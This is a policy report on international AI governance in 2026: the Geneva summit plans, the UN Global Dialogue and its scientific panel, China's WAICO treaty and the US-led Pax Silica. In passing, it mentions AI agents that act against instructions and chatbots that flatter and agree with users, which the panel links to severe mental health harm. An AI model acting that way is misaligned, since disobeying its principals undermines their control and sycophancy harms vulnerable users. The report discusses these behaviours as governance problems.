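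The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), in which the ten countries and the EU that had met on Bletchley's second day agreed to coordinate their research on AI safety. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members included Kenya, but not Germany or Italy. They have since tested models together, including AI agents, to find out why institutes get different results from the same test. Agreeing on how to run a test is a modest step, but any shared threshold would depend on it.

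The safety institutes and their network have also dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new names reflect a change in politics more than an end to the work. The United States remained a member after refusing to sign in Paris, which suggests that officials can keep cooperating on technical tests when their leaders disagree about governance. China has never belonged to the network.

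### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

In *AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026), published in January 2026, the Swiss government confirmed that it wanted to host the fifth summit and left the final decision to the meeting in New Delhi three weeks later. President Guy Parmelin announced there that Geneva was ready. He also said that Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). Hickok and colleagues add that the Emirates had also announced that they would co-host in 2027, but that this was still unconfirmed in March. The Swiss plans published in August mention only Swiss organisers.

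The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month after the UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is therefore an official aim again, alongside several others. Fabiola Gianotti, the Italian physicist who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, leads the preparations as the government's delegate. She has no background in arms control or treaty-making, but she kept CERN's two dozen member states together during her tenure.

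The main event should cost around 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government says that their money will not affect the agenda or the political results. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, conceded in September that the budget was rather small but predicted success. Before the summit, the organisers will hold consultations and events called "Road to Geneva", which BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes as open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported from the UN dialogue in July that Rösti also wants developing countries to take part and wants to connect rule-making more closely with science and practice.

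The published plans include partnerships, initiatives and "joint approaches", but no commitment to a negotiated declaration, let alone one that returns to thresholds. In October, Swiss members of parliament from every political group called on the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026).

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues submitted a motion asking the Swiss government to use the Geneva summit to start an international process towards a binding agreement on the severe risks of highly capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the government shares part of the concern but opposes the motion. The government supports a separate motion from all the parliamentary groups, which asks for a more ambitious summit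 and funding for it. Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament who backs that motion, writes in *Parldigi direkt* that the government hesitated at first but has since become keen on the subject.

Andrey wants the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for handling extreme risks, along with standards and independent testing. The model is the Basel committee, where central banks and regulators have negotiated rules for the world's largest banks for fifty years. That committee has a permanent secretariat and meets several times a year, whereas Switzerland has one summit and about seven months left to prepare it. The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028, and no rule yet obliges it to continue what Geneva begins.

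## United Nations forums that discuss without negotiating

The United Nations runs two forums that, unlike all four AI summits, do not end with a text for governments to endorse. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has met every year since 2006, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in July 2026. Both are open to every state and admit companies, researchers and civil society groups, but neither can adopt rules. The IGF's long record is the best available evidence of what such a forum can achieve.

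### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) came out of a failed negotiation. At the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN conference that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, many governments wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee the internet's system of names and addresses. ICANN, a nonprofit in California, ran the system under a contract with the US government, which refused to give up its role. In Tunis the two sides agreed to leave that arrangement in place and to create the IGF, where everyone could continue to debate it.

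The Tunis Agenda gives the Internet Governance Forum twelve tasks, including discussing public policy, getting bodies with overlapping responsibilities to talk to one another, and drawing attention to new problems. It describes the forum as "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding" and gives it no oversight of any other institution. It allows the forum to make recommendations "where appropriate", but participants have never agreed on a procedure for adopting any. Instead, chairs have issued summaries, and since 2017 the organisers have published a few pages of "messages" from the sessions, which nobody negotiates.

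The IGF moves to a new host nearly every year, from Athens in 2006 to Lillestrøm in Norway in 2025. The host government pays for most of the meeting but has less freedom to set the programme than the host of an AI summit, because an advisory group of about 40 people draws it up. The UN Secretary-General appoints the group's members from governments, business, civil society and the technical community. Hosts still have some influence. In Athens, the organisers kept the dispute over ICANN off the main programme. A year later the host was Brazil, one of the governments that had wanted to change the system, and the subject got a main session.

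Funding has been the forum's weak point. Donors, including European governments and ICANN, pay voluntarily into a trust fund that supports a few staff in Geneva. When the secretariat's first head left in early 2011, the UN did not fill the post for years. The General Assembly also renewed the forum's mandate only temporarily, for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015.

That changed with WSIS+20, the Assembly's twenty-year review of the Tunis agreements, which was adopted by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum and asked the Secretary-General to propose a steadier way of paying for it. It did not give the IGF any power to negotiate, and it kept the IGF separate from the WSIS Forum, a yearly meeting in Geneva that the ITU organises with other UN agencies. It also reaffirmed the WSIS Forum as the main place for carrying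 out the original summit's development aims, so small delegations still have two meetings to attend.

### Whether the talk reaches bodies that decide

People have called the IGF a talking shop since its early years. In a 2008 book about the forum, the Australian lawyer Jeremy Malcolm argued that it was neglecting the part of its mandate about making recommendations. A UN working group asked for more tangible results in 2012, and the forum responded by setting up groups that work between annual meetings and publish good practices.

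The critics' best evidence is NETmundial, a conference held in São Paulo in 2014. Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American surveillance the year before, and the Brazilian government wanted an agreed text on how to govern the internet. Instead of waiting for the 2015 IGF, which it was due to host, Brazil convened NETmundial separately with ICANN's help. Governments, companies and civil society groups finished a statement of principles there in two days, over objections from Russia and Cuba. The participants were much the same people who went to the IGF, so they could evidently agree on a text when they had a draft and a deadline.

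Defenders of the IGF reply that bodies with the power to act take up ideas from the forum. A volunteer group at the IGF wrote a charter of human rights for the internet, and the Council of Europe consulted the group when preparing its own guide to internet users' rights, which its member governments adopted in 2014. In 2023 Japan, which held the G7 presidency, hosted the IGF in Kyoto and presented the G7's Hiroshima Process there to countries that had no part in writing it. Organisers in more than 150 countries and regions have also set up local versions of the forum, some of which have brought officials and civil society groups together on internet policy for the first time.

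These examples are better evidence of contact than of influence. The Council of Europe had worked on online rights for years, and Japan could have explained the Hiroshima Process elsewhere. The same officials and campaigners attend many meetings, so it is hard to tell where they picked up an idea. Most of the evidence consists of case studies and participants' own accounts, and participants tend to speak well of a forum they chose to attend.

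Negotiation doesn't always produce a useful agreement. In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to renegotiate an ITU treaty on telecommunications. Eighty-nine states signed the new treaty and 55 did not, largely because the United States and its allies thought it would extend the ITU's authority to the internet. The same governments kept meeting at the IGF, where none of them had to sign or refuse anything. The main strength of this design seems to be that it keeps opponents in contact while they disagree. But it also lets a government that likes the current arrangements delay changing them by discussing the changes for as long as it wishes.

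### The Global Dialogue's mandate

The Global Dialogue has a similar design, which governments also reached through bargaining. They had promised a dialogue and a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the 2024 Pact for the Future. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) describes months of difficult negotiations, led by Costa Rica and Spain, over how the two would work. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, published by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, reports that an earlier draft provided for governments to negotiate a declaration. In the final version, governments promised only consultations on "common understandings", which would not take place until the second session.

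The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025). Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that this leaves unclear how they should treat technology with both civilian and military uses. For example, a hospital and an army could both use a model that finds security flaws in software.

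Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN, co-chaired the first session. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the choice of two small countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that usually lead such forums. The co-chairs had more help than most hosts of an AI summit. The United Nations (2026) describes a joint secretariat of the Secretary-General's office, the UN's digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO. These offices can keep the records when the co-chairs change, although none of them works only for the Dialogue.

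López and Tammsaar spent the first half of 2026 consulting online, in person and in writing. They asked what the Dialogue should discuss, which existing initiatives it should build on and what it could add to them. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the about 1,500 written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of contributor. The consultation drew a much wider range of views than the AI summits gathered before writing their declarations. Aneja and Gupta add that it is unclear how far the organisers will use the suggestions.

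Transparency, accountability and human oversight ranked highly in the submissions. Governments favoured capacity-building, while most other groups put safety first, but this does not mean that governments are indifferent to safety. Most UN members are developing countries that import their AI, so capacity-building is bound to rank highly when every government can state its priorities, while many of the civil society groups and researchers who follow AI policy specialise in the harms of AI. Submissions were also voluntary, so the ranking does not measure public opinion. The two aims overlap, since a ministry without technical staff can't test a model or investigate an accident, but they compete for money and for time on an agenda. A forum that negotiated would have to decide which to put first, whereas the Dialogue gave each its own session.

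### Two days in Geneva

The July session covered four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights. After the thematic sessions, the second day ended with a 90-minute plenary called "Dialogue of Dialogues". According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the plenary was meant to let governments and others reflect on what they had heard and on how their efforts complement one another. Coordination between forums was therefore an official subject of the session.

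At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although military AI lies outside the Dialogue's mandate. Participants had no procedure for adopting any of these proposals.

Accounts of attendance differ, partly because they count different things. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts official delegations, which came from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the same figure and a headcount of more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries, probably including countries whose companies or campaigners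 came without a government delegation. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the lowest figure, 2,200 people from over 100 countries. It attributes this to remarks by the co-chairs just after the session, so it may be an early count. No source explains the gap between 3,000 and 4,200. Accounts that speak of all 193 member states meeting are counting those with a right to attend.

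The United States, the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies, treated the meeting as a minor one. It sent no senior official, and Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent, but Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke for it and stressed economic growth and the adoption of AI.

### What the co-chairs' summary can do

López and Tammsaar published their summary on 8 September, two months after the session. It runs to 18 pages, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an essay from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Because it is a chair's summary, López and Tammsaar could record disagreement, and they acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". A diplomat can cite the summary to show that a subject came up and had support,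 but it isn't evidence that any particular government agreed to anything.

The co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
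- Governments and others must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to look for coherence among existing initiatives.

Few governments would object to any of this, and the second point names no sum and no donor. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, had asked governments in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) to back their commitments with financing and measurable progress, both of which are missing here. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes civil society groups' request that the summary include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. None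 of these prohibitions appears among the four areas of convergence.

The convergence on human rights looks weaker in governments' written statements, which *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compared. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The governments that left out human rights did not necessarily oppose them, and many had accepted language on human rights in the Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI. Almost everyone supports child protection, which may also explain the apparent agreement on the rest of the summary's paragraph. Still, the summary did not have to test whether the convergence was real, as a negotiated text would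 have.

The same scholars think that access to AI is the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments, because it recurs in the statements and fits the UN's development work. Aneja and Gupta are wary of this theme. They argue that it treats a lack of AI as a deficit and leaves aside who profits when a risky technology spreads. They also note that the Dialogue paid little attention to which companies and governments cause the harms under discussion. The Dialogue probably favors promises of wider access over naming those responsible because it has to keep every government involved, and such promises offend nobody.

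Supporters of the Dialogue mostly defend it on grounds of legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI* explains that many of the countries that pushed for it see the UN as the only platform where every country can help shape global rules. The Center on International Cooperation accepts this but points out that the same membership that makes the forum legitimate also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all members will accept. Aneja and Gupta go further, arguing that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms, so another place to discuss them adds little without the authority to turn discussion into obligations.

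Their argument is strongest for problems that governments have discussed for a decade, such as biased software or mass surveillance. It is weaker for newer problems that most foreign ministries are still learning about, such as AI agents that act against instructions. Discussion can also reduce duplicated effort, because officials find out what other bodies are doing, but it can't settle a conflict between two rules.

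### The scientific panel

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years. The UN received more than 2,600 applications. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's nominees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

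The panel's members had three months to write their preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They presented it on the Dialogue's first day. Its central argument is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling those agents lag behind. It also linked severe mental health harm to chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users.

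The panel also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It concluded that the gap between countries comes from unequal power to influence how AI develops as well as unequal access to it. On this view, giving a government cheap AI tools does not close the gap if that government has no say over their design.

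The panel made no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its work on evidence, and the Assembly had asked for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. This restraint makes sense for a body whose members come from rival countries, but it is hard to maintain in public. In September Bengio addressed a high-level Security Council meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. These were his own views, but Xinhua identified him as the panel's co-chair, and governments that dislike the proposals may attribute them to the panel.

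Two days after the panel presented the report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in *Tech Policy Press* that the report does not establish the panel's independence. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel. The panel does have formal safeguards. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not join. Governments do not approve its reports line by line, although they do approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel that way.

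Those rules deal mainly with pressure from governments. Companies are a harder problem, because they hold most of the evidence about their own models. At the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants complained that outsiders can see little of how leading developers manage risk beyond what the companies publish. Even an independent panel depends on those publications if it cannot demand documents.

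### The second session and a divided vote

The Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after the second, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as the new co-chairs. The panel's mandate lasts until early 2029, so unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel will have no Dialogue at which to present its later reports.

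The new co-chairs have a harder task than López and Tammsaar did. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Common understandings aren't quite a declaration, but diplomats who have to agree on something usually start bargaining over its wording. The Center had proposed in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) that the Dialogue work from a roadmap with a set sequence of priorities. This would give the co-chairs a narrower subject than AI governance as a whole.

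A vote in late November 2026 suggests how difficult this may be. Russia had introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development and addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), so fewer than half of the participating states voted in favour. The full Assembly must still adopt the draft.

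Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, reports for Russian state media that Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian deputy ambassador, said the draft treats AI as a technology for everyone. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

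Russia's sponsorship surely lost the draft some votes, and the committee's members were quarrelsome, putting twelve of the thirteen texts they approved to a recorded vote. But a draft on sand and dust storms still passed by 179 votes to 3. Fifteen months earlier, all of these governments had agreed to talk about AI by letting resolution 79/325 through without a vote. They divided when Russia proposed a text about the purpose of those talks.

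Zambia abstained for a more practical reason. Its delegate said that nobody had secured the money developing countries would need to take a meaningful part in the May session. Zambia and China together lead a UN group on AI capacity-building, so Zambia might have seemed likely to support the draft.

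## The World AI Cooperation Organization and competing groups

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in the same month that the UN held a dialogue on AI. WAICO's members will be able to make decisions by vote, whereas the UN dialogue had no power to adopt anything. WAICO has a treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai, and it had 38 founding members by November 2026. The United States has formed its own group, Pax Silica, with partner countries to deal with AI supply chains.

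Political scientists would call WAICO a case of competitive regime creation. Morse and Keohane argued that a coalition founds a new institution when it dislikes how an existing one works, cannot change it from within and has a credible alternative outside. This takes more effort than forum shopping among existing bodies. For example, Germany and its partners founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency, a club of rich oil-importing countries, gave renewables too little priority. The two agencies signed a partnership in 2012 and now publish some work together, so a new institution can come to cooperate with the one it was founded to challenge.

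The concept does not quite fit China. China has never belonged to the G7, the OECD or GPAI, so it could not have tried and failed to reform them from within. It does belong to the UN, and it endorsed three of the four AI summit declarations. It mainly objects to groups that left out both China and most developing countries.

### From proposal to treaty

The Chinese government issued its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a statement of principles that stressed national sovereignty and wider access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed turning the initiative into an organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A year of preparation followed, mostly out of public view. As late as June 2026, according to Guey and colleagues, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no published rules.

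Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists senior figures from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that on 17 July President Xi Jinping promised that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that most of them sent an ambassador or a more junior diplomat.

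By early November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua, and three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to do so. Calling the other 37 countries members overstates their status, because they have signed the agreement but most still have to ratify it. WAICO cannot legally begin until three countries have ratified the agreement.

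### How WAICO will work

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI, as does the UN's Global Dialogue. WAICO is supposed to match members that need AI products and services with members that can supply them, help countries build capacity, and encourage open-source development. It is also supposed to coordinate members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to promote convergence with the UN's work.

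WAICO will have two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits on the Council, which meets in full once a year and elects a chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the Council can also set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

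WAICO's voting rule is unusual among AI forums. At least two thirds of the members must attend, and they must first try to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt the decision. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision if all of them voted. A single objector therefore cannot block a decision indefinitely, as it could in a forum that requires consensus. The rule does not give China a veto either, although China has little need of one to get its way most of the time, because it launched and hosts the organisation.

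Magliveras worries about how small WAICO could be at the start. With only three ratifications, the quorum would be two members, and he warns that a single vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of the required two thirds. But his broader concern is fair, because three states could write the rules of procedure and financial regulations that later members would have to accept.

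Members will pay annual contributions on a scale derived from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the least developed. The Council may also consider each member's development and ability to pay. Governments, companies and individuals can give money too, if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. This safeguard will matter if AI companies become donors, because one of WAICO's jobs is to help members find suppliers. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could charge for services.

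Any state may apply to join, and the agreement contains no test of values or political system. The Council must approve each application, however, so a majority large enough to make other decisions could presumably keep a country out. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

The agreement does not define the chair's powers, and the Council has not yet set how much each member pays. It is also unclear how far the Council's decisions would bind members. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could eventually produce binding principles on AI without negotiating another treaty, but that depends on governments accepting them. In his analysis, members' clearest duty is to pay the annual contribution. He identifies no duty to test AI models, report accidents or restrict dangerous systems.

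This supports the sceptics, who doubted before the signing that WAICO would achieve much. Guey and colleagues summarise the sceptics' main objections as being that nobody had specified who would pay, who would decide, or how an organisation open to everyone could make effective rules. The agreement partly answers the first two but barely addresses the third, and a membership that includes Russia, Brazil, Iran and Kenya will find it hard to agree on strict rules, even by a two-thirds vote.

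### WAICO among fifteen instruments

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues used Chinese official statements to score WAICO on their index of orientation, where positive scores mean a leaning towards sovereignty and development. WAICO scored +2.0, while the EU AI Act scored −2.0. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative, which scored +1.5, combine a score above +1.0 with membership open to every state. The initiative is a declaration, so WAICO would be the first organisation to combine the two.

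One objection is that the position looks empty only because the study left out bodies such as the ITU, which has nearly universal membership and has worked for years to spread digital technology. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency within the UN and does not make general rules for AI. This answer is sound, but it means WAICO differs from existing bodies in a fairly narrow way. The ITU and other UN agencies already do much of the capacity-building that WAICO plans, so a developing country can receive training without joining a new organisation.

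The study also scored how fully each institution had been set up, giving one point for each of the five criteria in the table below that it met. WAICO scored 1 out of 5 in June, but the signed agreement changes that considerably.

| Criterion | In the signed agreement | In practice by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public charter | Yes | Signed, but not yet in force |
| Secretariat | Named as one of two organs | Still being set up |
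| Budget | Sources of money and a basis for contributions | Council has yet to set contributions |
| Voting rules | Consensus, then two thirds | Untested |
| Defined membership | Open to all states, with Council approval | 38 signatories; China has ratified |

WAICO scores 3 if we count its charter, voting rules and membership, but not its secretariat, which has no staff, or its budget, which has no contributions. That is level with the UN's Dialogue and scientific panel and below GPAI and the OECD principles, which score 4. Counting the secretariat and budget as well would now give WAICO 5, the same as the EU AI Act, which seems too high for an organisation that doesn't yet legally exist. The range from 3 to 5 also shows a weakness in the measure, which records whether an institution has rules and organs but not whether anyone uses them.

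Similar caution applies to its orientation score. Guey and colleagues coded WAICO's aims from founding statements, but they coded several of the comparison cases from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. The signed agreement does include safe and trustworthy AI among its purposes. WAICO would probably still score well above zero, since most of its aims concern access and cooperation, but nobody has published a new coding.

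Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that its founding text would contain no test of values, and that its membership would overlap little with GPAI's. All three predictions have held up so far. SESEC lists 37 signatories: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the OECD. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had also joined GPAI, and Serbia hosted GPAI's summit in December 2024. The predictions were fairly safe, because Chinese officials had already promised open membership and had aimed the proposal at developing countries.

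### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supplies AI depends on, such as critical minerals, energy and semiconductors. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries by the group's second summit in June 2026, plus the EU and Taiwan. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories in August. The counts probably differ because the two sources treat the EU and Taiwan differently.

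At the June summit, 35 governments signed a broader text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They supported regulation that favours innovation, joint research, investment in data centres and cooperation in exporting their AI technology. The text does not contain the words "safety" or "human rights".

Guey and colleagues did not include Pax Silica among their fifteen cases, and it would fit their index poorly. Because its statement stresses neither rights nor safety, it would score near the middle or slightly on the positive side, far from the EU AI Act. Their contrast between rights and safety on one side and sovereignty and development on the other describes the difference between the EU and China fairly well. It is much less useful for comparing the United States and China, since in 2026 both governments mostly talk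 about spreading AI and disagree over whose AI it should be.

Pax Silica is also a looser arrangement than WAICO. Its declaration is not binding, and the practical work happens through separate agreements between the United States and each partner. Projects include an AI training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot to modernise customs and shipping in Panama, and a proposed industrial park in the Philippines. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far, and notes complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and oddly selective in leaving out Canada and Mexico.

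### Rival blocs or a home for the left out

Some of the best evidence that the two groups are hardening into blocs comes from American officials. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, said he did not want a "purity test" for partners that also worked with China, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). By August his department had come close to setting one in a draft letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the department wrote in the draft that a place in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The draft does not name China. An American official told Reuters that the point was that "you can't have it both ways".

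Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they might change it first. In *Pax Silica*, Stanciuc (2026) sees a gap between the letter's tone and the group's legal basis, which is a non-binding framework.

Kazakhstan prompted the alarm by joining Pax Silica in June 2026, bringing large reserves of critical minerals, and then signing the WAICO agreement in July. As of August, it was the only country known to have joined both. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October commentary by Assel Bitabar, explains that the country needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules. Joining both is easier for Kazakhstan than it would be for most countries because both powers want its minerals.

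An American attempt to make countries choose might fail. In 2015 the Obama administration urged its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another Chinese-led institution, but Britain, Germany and France joined anyway. The political analyst Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), calls Pax Silica good and overdue but doubts that it is wise to tie it to a choice between the two powers. Many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and they cannot be sure that Donald Trump's policies will last. Washington's own plans don't fully follow the division either, since Bean reports that a later phase of the shipping project would include Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO.

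The other reading is that WAICO serves countries that the older groups left out. Its membership supports this, since countries such as Lesotho, Togo and Dominica have obvious reasons to want training, cheap AI models and a vote, and little reason to take sides over advanced chips. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* quotes an Asian diplomat as saying that China had been making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity.

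UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave this view some support. He attended the signing, and in Shanghai the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI and that every nation needed a say. His remarks warmly endorsed broad participation but gave weaker support to WAICO's particular rules. They also did not commit the UN's member states, which have taken no collective decision to back the organisation.

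It is still uncertain what members will receive. Five thousand training places over five years means 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, or fewer than ten per country. That could make a difference to a ministry with two people working on AI, but it would not close the gap in computing power that the UN's scientific panel described. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether WAICO's open structure will produce pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese-led standards by default. If a country's trainers, models and data centres all come from China, it may well adopt Chinese standards too, even without a vote in the Council.

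Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries form a common position and then take it to larger forums. That seems more plausible than WAICO becoming a rival rule-maker, at least for the next few years. Washington and Beijing are recruiting because they are rivals, but small countries sign more for access to technology than because of that rivalry. The pressure to choose between groups has so far come mainly from the American side, since Magliveras describes nothing in the WAICO agreement that would stop a member from joining others.

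### Members that also attend the AI summits

Members of both groups have also taken part in the AI summits. All seven original signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, as did Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya, which later joined WAICO. A wider mix of countries endorsed the text of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, including China, Russia and Iran as well as the United States, Japan and Israel. Despite the weakness of that text, the summits are one of the few AI forums outside the UN where members of both groups still endorse the same document.

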